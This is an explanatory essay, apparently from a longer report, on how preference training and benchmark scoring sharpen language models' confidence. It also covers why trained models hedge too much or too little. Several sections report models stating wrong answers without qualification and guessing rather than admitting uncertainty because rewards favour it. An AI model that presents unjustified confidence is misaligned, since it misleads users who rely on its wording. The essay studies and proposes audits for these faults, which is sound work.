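Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and these are also the answers' chances of being right. A reward model that evaluated the evidence perfectly would reward each answer with its chance of being right, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A verifier has the same effect, because a model that can't distinguish the questions gets these same rewards on average.

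With β = 0.05, training adds 0.2/0.05 = 4 to the log odds of A. The model's odds of answering A rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e⁴, or about 82 to 1. That is a probability of 98.8%, but A is still right 60% of the time.

Accuracy improves, however. A model that samples its answers is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time before training and 59.8% of the time afterwards, because it then rarely gives the weaker answer. A developer who tracked only accuracy would miss that the model's ECE rises from zero to 0.39 and its log loss on these questions from 0.67 to 1.77.

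The table gives the trained model's probability for its top answer at other starting points, again with a reward equal to an answer's chance of being right.

| Chance that A is right | Trained probability, β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 57% | 67% | 90% |
| 60% | 65% | 80% | 98.8% |
| 70% | 78% | 95% | 99.99% |
| 80% | 88% | 98.8% | over 99.99% |

A larger β slows the sharpening but doesn't prevent it. Only an exact tie stays where it was.

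Rewards learned from comparisons have a similar effect. Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 60% and B 40%, and raters prefer A in 60% of comparisons, exactly as the evidence warrants. The reward model's loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. With β = 0.1, training adds 4.05 to A's log odds, which raises its probability to 98.9%. In general, if the scores match the reference model's probabilities like this, the optimum raises each probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales them to sum to 1. Sampling from the reference model at a temperature of β/(1 + β), here about 0.09, gives the same distribution. DPO has the same optimum because it is derived from the same formula. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for cases where the less preferred answers almost disappear.

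### Is sharpening a fault?

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, argued in 2023 that a helpful model should consistently give the answer its evidence favours. If the evidence favours A over B by 80% to 20%, the person asking wants the model to answer A every time, or better still "probably A", and is not helped if it answers B in a fifth of conversations.

On this view, preference training changes what a model's answer probabilities mean. A pretrained model's probabilities forecast what text comes next, so with a suitable prompt they amount to an estimate of how likely each answer is to be true. After preference training, they describe a choice of what to say. Most people who think "yes" is 80% likely to be true, and have to pick one word, will likewise say "yes" every time, not 80% of the time.

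Christiano conceded that the change has a drawback, since he expected a probability stated by the model to be worse than one taken from the pretrained model's token probabilities, unless the model reasoned first. He also thought that RLHF probably isn't a proper scoring rule even when the model has to state its uncertainty as a number, because learned rewards don't handle quantities well.

Another participant in the same discussion accepted that the gap between the two probabilities may do no harm if a developer can recover calibrated ones by asking the model. But they replied that training that directly favours calibrated token probabilities is still worthwhile, because the developer can then rely on those probabilities without the extra step.

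In the worked example, the two probabilities diverge even though the reward depends only on correctness. The reply was therefore wrong to suggest that, on a plain yes-or-no question, they should differ only if something besides factual accuracy affects the reward. They diverge because the expected reward rises linearly with the probability the model gives the better answer, so it is highest when that probability is 100%. A proper scoring rule would instead give the best expected score when the probability matches the true frequency.

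Christiano's argument is sound about answer quality, but sharpening still removes a measure of the model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that token probabilities matter for systems that decide whether to accept or withhold an answer. A model that assigns 99% to nearly every answer is little use to such a system, even if its answers are good.

### GPT-4 before and after

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) includes a pair of plots showing the model's calibration before and after post-training. They compare the probability the model gave each answer option's token with how often such options were right, on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. The pretrained model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007, which is close to perfect. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074.

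The trained model's ECE is worse than it looks, because the plots count all four options for each question. A model that put all its probability on one option and was right 86% of the time would have an ECE of only 0.07, since it would be 14 points too high on the chosen option and just under 5 points too low on each of the others. GPT-4 scored 86% on the full MMLU. If the subset was about as difficult, the trained model's ECE was as large as if it had put all its probability on one option every time.

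One participant in the 2023 discussion objected that Christiano's account didn't explain the shape of the second plot, in which options at 10–40% confidence were much better calibrated than options at 60–90%. Sharpening can produce this shape when there are more than two options. Suppose four options have a 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% chance of being right, the reward equals that chance, and β = 0.2. The model's probability for the leading option rises to 64%, which is 24 points too high. The other three each lose a third of that and fall to 12%, which is only 8 points too low.

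OpenAI also found that the pretrained and RLHF versions did equally well, on average, on the multiple-choice questions in the exams it tested. So the model's overall accuracy on these questions had not fallen, as one would expect if training had mainly sharpened its probabilities. The result doesn't show which stage of training caused the loss of calibration, since OpenAI published no details of its training method and compared only the models from the start and end of the process.

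### Supervised fine-tuning or preference training?

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tested the two stages separately on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. They measured ECE on predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions.

Supervised fine-tuning caused the loss of calibration. The researchers compared equal-sized samples from two datasets of instructions and answers: Alpaca, which a language model generated, and OpenAssistant, which human volunteers wrote. Calibration worsened most when they trained all of the model's parameters on Alpaca. It also got worse in almost every set-up as they repeated the data, up to three passes. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the original after one pass, then quickly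 got worse.

RLHF on top of the Alpaca-trained model caused no significant further harm to calibration, even after three passes. Zhu and colleagues called this surprising and concluded that RLHF might not harm calibration in a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. Accuracy stayed roughly stable throughout.

This was a mild test of RLHF, though. The researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. In their supervised experiments with LoRA, ECE rose by only around 0.001 from one pass to the next. The reward model relied on GPT-4's rankings of answers, not human preferences. The RLHF stage also started from a model that was already miscalibrated, and its prompts were general instructions rather than exam questions. If a reward model scores the letters A and B alike, the formula predicts no change in the odds between them, so MMLU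 may have missed sharpening elsewhere.

Supervised fine-tuning can also hurt calibration, even though it uses the log loss, a proper scoring rule. A proper scoring rule favours calibration only on data like the training data, and only while the loss on unseen data is still falling. A model that has begun to memorise its examples can lower its training loss by becoming more certain of them. Nakkiran and colleagues explain overconfident image classifiers this way, since developers often keep training them after test loss starts to rise, because accuracy is still improving. Language model developers usually stop before that point. Three passes over a small, uniform dataset may have taken LLaMA-7B past it, which would explain why the first pass on OpenAssistant helped calibration and later passes hurt it.

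Nakkiran and colleagues also connect calibration with the formula for π*. The formula multiplies each of the reference model's answer probabilities by the exponential of a number, r/β, and rescales the total to 1. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if its log loss can't be lowered by an operation of this kind on its leading answer, using a number that depends only on the model's confidence. In the worked example, preference training performs such an operation on a calibrated model, so it can't lower the log loss, and it raised the loss from 0.67 to 1.77.

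The theory therefore predicts that models trained with the log loss will be calibrated. It gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or training with a verifier, but doesn't rule it out. The prediction assumes that pretraining makes every easy improvement, which the researchers have only partly proved.

To test the prediction, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group's answer was right. They ran more than 650 evaluations on two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions, using models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and other families.

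On short answers, even pretrained models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, and more accurate pretrained models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

The closest comparison of the two stages used three versions of Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This is good evidence for sharpening, because confidence was measured as how often the model repeated its most common answer. It also suggests that DPO causes the miscalibration, whereas Zhu and colleagues traced it to supervised fine-tuning.

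The two results can both be right. Zhu and colleagues repeated a narrow dataset and then applied a gentle form of RLHF, while DPO can be harsher because its loss on a pair of answers keeps falling as the gap between them grows. If raters judged the same pair many times and disagreed, the loss would have a minimum, as in the 60% example, but a pair that appears only once has no conflicting judgment to limit the gap. The studies also measured confidence differently, one from a single token and the other from repeated samples. Neither shows how much of the damage each stage does in general, since the first used one base model and the second used one series of three models.

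Sharpening can improve an underconfident model's calibration by concentrating its answers somewhat. Pretrained models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step through grade-school maths problems. Their most common answer was nearly always right but made up too small a share of the samples. Post-trained models that reasoned first were still underconfident on those problems but overconfident on harder, competition-level ones.

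### The chat format and ownership of the answer

Developers normally use a post-trained model through a chat template, which marks some text as the user's turn and the rest as the assistant's. Most comparisons with a pretrained model therefore change both the training and the format. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effects of training and format by running MMLU questions through the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of six open models, testing the tuned versions with and without the template. The instruction-tuned versions were the finished models that developers released, so the comparison can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference training.

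The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of token confidence. The last column is the share of questions the tuned model got wrong when it used the template.

| Model | Pretrained | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6% | 11.8% | 16.7% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7% | 8.0% | 10.9% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3% | 24.0% | 24.2% | 27.0% |
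| Qwen3 30B | 4.0% | 11.3% | 13.7% | 16.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2% | 38.4% | 42.1% | 41.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3% | 22.3% | 24.5% | 25.5% |

On average, the training raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points and the template added another 2.7. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that training is the main cause of the miscalibration and that the template worsens it. This holds on average, but the template accounts for about half of the increase in the two Llama models and almost none of it in Qwen3 4B. Accuracy rose in all six models, with the training adding an average of 3.7 points and the template 1.1.

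The last column shows how far the sharpening went. A model that was 100% confident in every answer it chose would have an ECE equal to its share of wrong answers. The two Gemma models are practically at that limit, and the Qwen models are not far from it, while the Llama models are about halfway. (The paper describes scoring all four options, but an average over four options couldn't be this high, so the figures must refer to the chosen answer. They are not comparable with GPT-4's 0.074.)

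Next, the researchers asked the models how confident they were in each of the four options to a question, one option at a time. They measured confidence as the probability of the token "true" when the model was asked whether the option was correct, as a stated percentage, and as a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The tuned models with the template were again worse calibrated than the pretrained ones. Averaged over the six models, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 10% to 29% for the "true" token, from 39% to 61% for percentages and from 34% to 50% for phrases.

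These results go against Christiano's 2023 guess that a model would state its confidence about as well after RLHF as before. They also seem to contradict Terranova and colleagues, who found that confidence expressed in words was generally better calibrated in tuned models. Part of the difference may come from the method. Three of the four options were wrong, so a model that expressed high confidence in every option would do very badly.

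The main experiment tested whether it matters who gives the answer. In one version, the option appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had chosen it, and the question referred to "your answer". In the other, the same option appeared in the user's turn, and the question referred to "the answer". The table shows how much higher the results were when the answer appeared as the model's own, averaged over the six models.

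| Measure | Increase in confidence | Increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 9.8 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 17.9 points |
| Choice of phrase | 26.8 points | 26.1 points |

Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, since only one can be right. The total was between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. The effect was in the same direction but usually smaller on grade-school maths, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options. It also appeared in GPT-5.2, where ECE rose by 8 to 11 points.

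Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They suggest that a model is more confident in an answer because it gave that answer. Some added confidence would be reasonable in normal use. If a model is right on 70% of four-option questions, an answer it chose is far more likely to be right than a random option. In the main experiment, the researchers put every option into the assistant's turn, including ones the model would never have chosen, so the added confidence was bound to be misleading. The results on questions without listed options are therefore better evidence of a real bias.

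The effect runs in the opposite direction to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list among the ways RLHF can distort confidence. But the user's turn presented the answer without claiming to believe it, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would respond to a user who insisted it was correct.

Sharpening concerns which answers a model gives and how often, while ownership is a separate explanation that concerns how the model assesses an answer already written. The formula for π*, which describes sharpening, does not depend on whose turn an answer appears in. The first table supports sharpening, and the second supports an additional bias in the confidence a model reports when asked. Reward models that favour confident wording may add to that bias.

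### Loss of knowledge or loss of expression?

Accuracy held steady in the GPT-4 and LLaMA-7B comparisons and rose in the six newer models, so the models had not lost the ability to answer correctly. It is harder to tell whether they had lost information about which of their answers were likely to be wrong.

That information survives in the worked example because a higher chance of being right always leads to a higher trained probability. The order of the answers doesn't change, so neither does AUROC. A developer who knew the rewards and β could subtract the added term and recover the original odds. But the differences can become too small to detect by sampling. With β = 0.05, answers that are right 70% and 80% of the time end up with probabilities of 99.986% and 99.99985%. The difference is still visible in the token probabilities, but 50 samples would almost certainly all give the same answer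 in both cases.

Real rewards also depend on length, tone and whatever else raters like, so training may add a lot to the log odds on one question and little on another where the evidence is just as strong. This can change the order of the model's confidences, and no single correction applied to all of them will then restore the original order.

Some evidence suggests that much of the order survives. Nakkiran and colleagues cite work by Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, who found that chat models' probabilities were miscalibrated on multiple-choice questions but still predicted which answers were correct. The size of the error can also be partly reversed. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a pretrained model to correct a post-trained model's confidence. The method cut GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%. For a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with supervised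 fine-tuning and DPO, it cut ECE on medical exam questions from 25.2% to 5.4%. These results are weaker evidence that the post-trained model kept its information about which answers are correct, because the pretrained model supplied some of its own and ECE doesn't measure that information.

In the ownership experiment, moving an answer to the user's turn improved calibration without any change to the model, which shows that at least part of the loss is in how the model expresses its confidence. The move didn't recover all of the lost calibration. Subtracting its average effect from the tuned models' ECE leaves about 43% for stated percentages, close to the pretrained models' 39%, and 24% for phrases, better than the pretrained models' 34%. For the "true" token it leaves 19%, still about twice the pretrained figure. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found no clear separation between the models'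 confidence in correct and incorrect options, which suggests that the problem isn't only the scale of the numbers.

Most of the measured loss of calibration seems to be in how models express confidence, but heavily sharpened models such as Gemma 3 4B may also have lost some of their information about likely errors. A developer can check by comparing the AUROC of token confidence before and after training, using unrounded log probabilities so that differences between confidences above 99% still count. If AUROC is unchanged, training has altered only the scale of the confidences. If it has fallen, the answer probabilities no longer contain some of the information about likely errors, though another measure, such as a probe of the model's internal activations, might still find it.

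## Why preference training produces too much hedging in some models and too little in others

Sharpening pushes the probability of a model's leading answers towards 100% whether or not raters like cautious prose, but training can change the wording in either direction. Hedges become more common if hedged answers score higher than direct ones, and rarer if they score lower. The direction depends on the raters, their instructions and the mistakes they fail to notice. As a result, one model hedges on an easy question while another states a wrong answer without qualification. Developers can check whether a set of preference data favors or discourages hedging before training on it.

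### The cannonball and the pumpkin

Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The 175-billion-parameter model's answer was that "there is no way to accurately predict what will happen", because of factors such as the weight of the cannonball and the material of the pumpkin. Only the last sentence listed likely outcomes, from knocking the pumpkin to the ground to obliterating it. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode. GPT-3 had no preference training, and its unhedged answer was that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and pulls the cannonball in. InstructGPT's answer was better, but it hedged heavily on a question with a fairly obvious answer.

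The researchers chose this prompt to illustrate the fault, but they didn't select among the model's answers to it. They didn't report how often such answers occurred.

OpenAI's researchers suspected that their own instructions partly caused the over-hedging. They had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, or admitting the limits of what one knows. Labellers may therefore have tended to favour answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to score hedges highly. This is plausible, because a reward model learns only from texts and rankings. If a labeller prefers a cautious answer, the ranking doesn't record whether the doubt was justified or just sounded responsible.

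But Ouyang and colleagues didn't test this conjecture. To test it, researchers would need to have labellers rank the same pairs of answers with and without the line about humility in their instructions, then compare the resulting reward models. Ouyang and colleagues call for more study of how different instructions affect a model's behaviour. They also suggest a remedy, adversarial data collection, in which people search for prompts that make the model fail and add the corrected examples to the training data.

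Another of their examples shows that a model can hedge a lot without being careful. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories, with plenty of "may", and added that no hard scientific evidence supported any of them. It did not question the false premise that eating socks after meditating is important, which was the part that most deserved doubt.

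### A reward model that marked down doubt

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite tendency. In 2023, the researchers gave 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. With an ordinary exam prompt, only 5% of answers had any wording about certainty. The researchers then asked the models to explain their reasoning, say how sure they were, or both. Across these prompts, 20% of answers had a strengthener, such as "I'm certain", and 14% had a hedge. Answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers with a hedge and 25% expected from blind guessing. The wording gave some indication of accuracy, but nearly half of the answers with a strengthener were wrong.

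To find the source of the emphasis, they compared three versions of GPT-3: the pretrained model, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with RLHF. The first two used more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF version used more strengtheners than hedges. The larger LLaMA-2 chat models showed the same reversal from their pretrained versions, but they had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so only the GPT-3 comparison is evidence that RLHF in particular was the cause. The smallest LLaMA-2 chat model and Claude Instant still used more hedges than strengtheners.

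Next the researchers tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it questions about capital cities with responses built from 30 common phrasings. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

They also counted hedges and strengtheners in four preference datasets used to train that reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, plain texts won 9% more often than texts with hedges or texts with strengtheners. So the raters preferred plain statements, mildly disliked expressions of doubt, and did not favor emphatic confidence.

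The reward model scored a plain answer 5.89 points higher than a hedged one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means a rater would prefer the plain answer 99.7% of the time, but the raters' actual choices would justify a gap of about 0.2 points at most. Part of the excess may come from the test itself. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, the response was only an opening such as "I think it's", with no answer after it, and such fragments would be rare in a reward model's training data. The direction of the bias is therefore better established than its size. Leng and colleagues found a related bias in reward models towards high numerical confidence scores.

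The difference between chosen and rejected texts may have another cause. Hedged answers are wrong more often than others, so raters who judged only correctness would still reject more of them. The reward-model test avoids this problem because its responses contained no claims that could be right or wrong.

### What users do with hedges and plain statements

Zhou and colleagues also studied how people respond to each kind of wording. In the first experiment, 25 people saw difficult questions about capital cities, along with the opening words of an imaginary AI agent's reply, and decided whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up. They relied on both strengthened replies and plain statements nearly 90% of the time, but looked up the answer for about 90% of hedged replies. Readers therefore treat an answer without a hedge as a confident one, so a model can mislead them without saying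 "I'm certain."

In the other experiments, participants saw Marvin's full answer to each of 50 questions, chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up, and then learned whether they had chosen well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got no points for looking it up. Each version of the game had 25 new participants.

When Marvin was emphatic only about right answers and hedged only wrong ones, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. In the overconfident version, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but emphatic. In the underconfident version, five of the first 20 were right but hedged. The last 30 answers were calibrated in both versions.

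| Version | Right choices, first 20 questions | Right choices, last 30 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident | 66% | 98% |

Underconfidence did more damage at first. Someone who always trusted Marvin's wording would have chosen correctly on 75% of the first 20 questions in either version, so participants in the underconfident game did worse than if they had taken every hedge at face value. But they recovered completely once the hedges became accurate. Participants in the overconfident game were still making mistakes after 30 calibrated questions. They had also become more willing to trust hedged answers, although every hedged answer in that version was wrong.

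Over all 50 questions the two groups were close, at 82% and 85%. They differed in how long the harm lasted, which matters more for an assistant that people use every day than for a single query. The evidence is limited because the participants were Americans playing a game about capitals, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of them. Marvin's wording in the calibrated rounds also separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, which no real model's wording does.

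### How one reward produces both faults

A simple reward can produce either InstructGPT's behaviour or the behaviour that Zhou and colleagues found. Suppose a direct answer earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, while a hedged answer earns a flat amount h either way. If the model's chance of being right is p, a direct answer earns on average

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so hedging pays whenever h > 2p − 1, or

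p < (1 + h)/2

With h = +0.5, hedging gives the model a higher expected reward whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. With h = −0.5, it does so only when that chance is below 25%. In Marvin's game, looking up the answer earned nothing, so h = 0 and the threshold is 50%.

The effect on a whole set of answers is large. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions and has a 95% chance of being right on 600 of them, 70% on 200, 40% on 100 and 10% on 100. It always gives its best answer, with or without a hedge, so it gets 760 right however training rewards hedging.

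| Reward for a hedge | Hedges when its chance of being right is below | Right answers with a hedge | Wrong answers without a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 75% | 190 of 760 (25%) | 30 of 240 (12.5%) |
| 0 | 50% | 50 of 760 (7%) | 90 of 240 (37.5%) |
| −0.5 | 25% | 10 of 760 (1%) | 150 of 240 (62.5%) |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row. Only the reward for hedging differs, and that difference is enough to turn a model that hedges too much into one that hedges too little.

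With a KL penalty, the model shifts gradually from hedging to answering directly as its chance of being right rises, instead of switching abruptly at the threshold. For example, with h = +0.5, β = 0.1, and a reference model that hedges half the time, the trained model hedges 95% of the time on questions where its chance of being right is 60%. At 80%, it still hedges 27% of the time, even though a direct answer gets a higher reward.

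A flat reward also does damage because it is the same for every hedge. "Probably Canberra" and "views differ and there is no single answer" earn the same, so the model has no incentive to choose the milder, more accurate wording. A hedged answer also earns the same reward whether it is right or wrong, so once the model hedges, it gains nothing by being right.

Mistakes that raters miss have the opposite effect and reduce hedging. Suppose raters notice only half of the wrong answers and score the rest as right. A wrong direct answer then scores 0 on average instead of −1. With h = +0.5, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%. With h = 0 or h = −0.5, hedging never scores better than answering directly. Raters are most likely to miss mistakes on difficult subjects, where hedges are most useful. OpenAI generally told its labellers to skip comparisons that needed expertise they lacked, which would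 reduce this problem but also leave the model with less training on hard questions.

The reward for a hedge can also vary with the kind of question, so a single model can hedge too much on some questions and too little on others. Raters may welcome a list of possibilities on an open question and find it irritating on an exam question. OpenAI made both InstructGPT, which gave no definite answer about the pumpkin, and the RLHF version of GPT-3 in Zhou and colleagues' comparison. Neither paper tested whether raters' preferences vary this way, but it would explain why one developer's models seemed to hedge too much in one paper and too little in the other.

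### How to audit preference data

A developer can check for these pressures by counting hedges in the data, scoring rewritten answers and reading the instructions that raters followed.

Hedge counts are easier to compare between answers of similar length, because longer answers have more room for hedges and raters often prefer longer answers. A recent paper, *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, controlled for length in a dataset where GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, had rated other models' answers about pictures. Among pairs whose lengths differed by 15% or less, the preferred answers had 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones (2,664 versus 1,794).

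The share of answers with at least one hedge differed much less (60.6% against 55.5%), so an audit that labels each answer only as hedged or not could miss most of such a bias.

After DPO on these labels, the model used 2.3 times as many hedges as before on three benchmarks, and on one of them the share of answers with a hedge rose from 11% to 55%. The researchers then labelled pairs from the same pool of answers with a different rule, which measured how much of an answer's content was also present in the model's internal representation of the image. Under this rule, preferred answers had only 1.02 times as many hedges as rejected ones. This is good evidence that the extra hedges came from the judge's ratings, not from the answers available. It doesn't prove that the judge was wrong to rate hedged answers higher, since the count didn't separate hedges on false descriptions from hedges on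 true ones. It also doesn't show that a judge of text-only answers would have the same preference.

A preference for hedges can also enter a dataset by accident. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, trained an open reward model on 1,000 pairs of medical answers in which the politer answer counted as the better one. The politer answers happened to have 37% more hedges. After this training, the correlation between the difference in score and the difference in hedging on other pairs rose from 0.07 to 0.26.

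Most of that 37% came from length. The chosen answers averaged 138.5 tokens and the rejected ones 107.2, with 4.4 and 4.1 hedges per 100 tokens. The chosen answers were also warmer and had more exclamation marks, so the experiment can't show that the reward model learned anything from the hedges themselves. Reading a few pairs would not have revealed the imbalance. In the pair that Puri and Prakash print, the rejected answer is the one full of "might", "generally" and "usually". For their other training data, they assigned length and amount of hedging independently of the label, which kept the difference in hedges below 3%. Anyone who generates preference pairs with a model can do the same.

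Three precautions make the count more reliable:

- Compare pairs in which both answers are right, or both are wrong. Otherwise a preference for correct answers can look like a dislike of hedging.
- Count separately for each type of question, because opposite biases can cancel out.
- Use enough pairs. A difference as small as the one between 5.02% and 4.47% would need roughly 11,500 pairs to reach significance at the 5% level.

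A count shows only what correlates with being chosen. To measure the effect of the hedge, the developer takes a few hundred questions with known answers and writes a right and a wrong answer to each, both in a direct and a hedged version. The reward model, or the model judge that supplies the labels, then scores all four replies. Suppose the average scores are as follows.

| | Direct | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
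| Right answer | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Wrong answer | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The hedge costs 0.6 points when the answer is right and gains 0.2 when it is wrong. If a is the gain and b is the cost, hedging pays when (1 − p)·a > p·b, or

p < a/(a + b)

Here the threshold is 0.2/0.8, or 25%, so this reward model would train a model to hedge too little. If it scored every hedged answer 0.4 points higher, the gain would be 0.6 and the loss 0.2, and the threshold would rise to 75%. If a is negative, a hedge lowers the score even of a wrong answer, and training will tend to remove all hedges. If b is negative, a hedge raises the score even of a right answer, and training will tend to add hedges everywhere. The scores for wrong answers already reflect the mistakes that the reward model doesn't detect, so the developer doesn't have to estimate those separately.

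To test whether a judge rewards hedging, the two versions of an answer should differ only in the hedge. In the image study, three current judges (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5) scored 96 answers before and after rewriting. Each judge's average score for the answers rose by 0.17 to 0.20 points, from between 2.1 and 2.4, although the answers' claims about the pictures stayed the same. But the rewriting also added an opening phrase and a filler sentence, so the gain can't be attributed to the hedges alone. Even a hedge on its own adds a few words, so a third version with a neutral phrase of the same length would show whether the judge is responding to doubt or to length.

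The test should also cover hedges of several strengths. A reward model that penalizes "I'm not sure" but not "probably" differs from one that penalizes both, and averaging the results for the two phrases would hide that difference.

An audit should cover the labelling instructions. A line such as "reward humility" gives labellers no way to tell useful doubt from padding. They need to know what to do when the question has a clear answer, when they can't check the answer, and when one answer is right but hedged and the other is wrong but direct. OpenAI researchers also answered labellers' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, so an audit should include such rulings as well as the written guide. If a model did the labelling, the audit should cover its prompt instead.

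Most of the InstructGPT comparisons had only one labeller. Having several people label a sample of pairs would show where they disagree about hedging. This is worth doing before changing any labels, because Zhou and colleagues warn that swapping labels to remove one bias could introduce others. They suggest training annotators to recognise a bias against uncertainty and adding more examples of justified uncertainty to the data.

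### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Benchmarks add to the pressure from preference data. Most reward guessing over answering "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues argue that this is partly why models keep stating falsehoods.

Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions. On 900 of them, each model is right 90% of the time. On each of the other 100, either model would have a 20% chance of being right if it guessed. One model answers "I don't know" to those 100, and the other guesses.

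| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when unsure | 810 | 90 | 100 | 81% |
| Guesses | 830 | 170 | 0 | 83% |

The guessing model makes almost twice as many mistakes as the cautious model but scores higher. In the earlier formula, a is zero because "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer, so abstaining never scores better than guessing. If the guessing model lost a point for each wrong answer, its guesses would lower its total by 60 points overall, and the cautious model would score higher.

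Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the benchmarks that already dominate leaderboards. They argue that a separate test for hallucination would do little while every other test still rewarded guessing. They call the remedy "socio-technical" because the people who run and report those benchmarks would have to agree on new rules.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it applies most directly to training with a verifier, where the test score is the reward. It affects preference training indirectly, when developers use test scores to choose which version to release. It also concerns abstention more than hedging. An answer key that accepts "Canberra" will usually accept "Probably Canberra" too, so ordinary scoring doesn't reward a model for dropping an honest "probably" or for adding an unnecessary one, and therefore can't explain the pumpkin answer.

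### How recent models behave

If the tests do encourage guessing, a model should usually answer a question even when it lacks the information it needs. Sadi and colleagues checked this in May 2026 with five open models: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. The models answered 98.3% of complete questions, and 39% of those answers were wrong. When the researchers removed the key name, the models still answered two-thirds of the questions, and the error rate rose to 52%. The models mentioned the missing information or stated which person or thing they had assumed in only 27 of 471 such answers.

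The models hedged somewhat more when a question was missing a name, but the increase was no larger for wrong guesses than for right ones, so the wording gave readers little warning of a wrong guess. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be chance. For right answers, the rate was 16.4% on incomplete questions and 8.2% on complete ones.

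Too little hedging was the larger fault here, since 40% of unhedged answers were wrong. About three-quarters of all wrong answers had no hedge, and this share varied considerably across current models, from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super.

These rates may not match what users see. The researchers told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which could discourage hedges, and set them to reason as little as possible or not at all. Hedges were also difficult to code. The two raters agreed only moderately at first, and matched perfectly after they reread the definitions and scored the answers again. The results fit the prediction about guessing, but the study didn't test the cause. It had no reference models for comparison, so it can't show how much of the behaviour came from preference training.

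Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed developers' current technical reports and model cards and found no calibration figures in them.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026, and its staff assessed the answers by hand. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the most sensitive topics. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. When the rules differed between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several gave a single answer as if it applied to the whole UK.

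Those answers left out facts rather than hedges. "In Scotland the rule is different" expresses no doubt. A word list wouldn't count it as a hedge, but a judge or rater might, since some definitions of hedging include every caveat. A developer who penalised such sentences to reduce over-hedging would train the model to make the mistake that Full Fact found.

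## Changing the reward so that accurate confidence pays

Ordinary preference training has no reward for accurate confidence, but a developer can add one. Researchers have tried correcting the reward model, adding a scoring rule, penalising wrong answers but not abstentions, and penalising hedges. A developer can check what such a reward encourages by taking a question that the model has a 60% chance of getting right and working out which stated confidence has the highest expected reward. If it is 60%, training favours honest reports, but a formula that looks reasonable can still put it at 100%, which favours exaggeration.

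### Correcting a reward model's bias towards confidence

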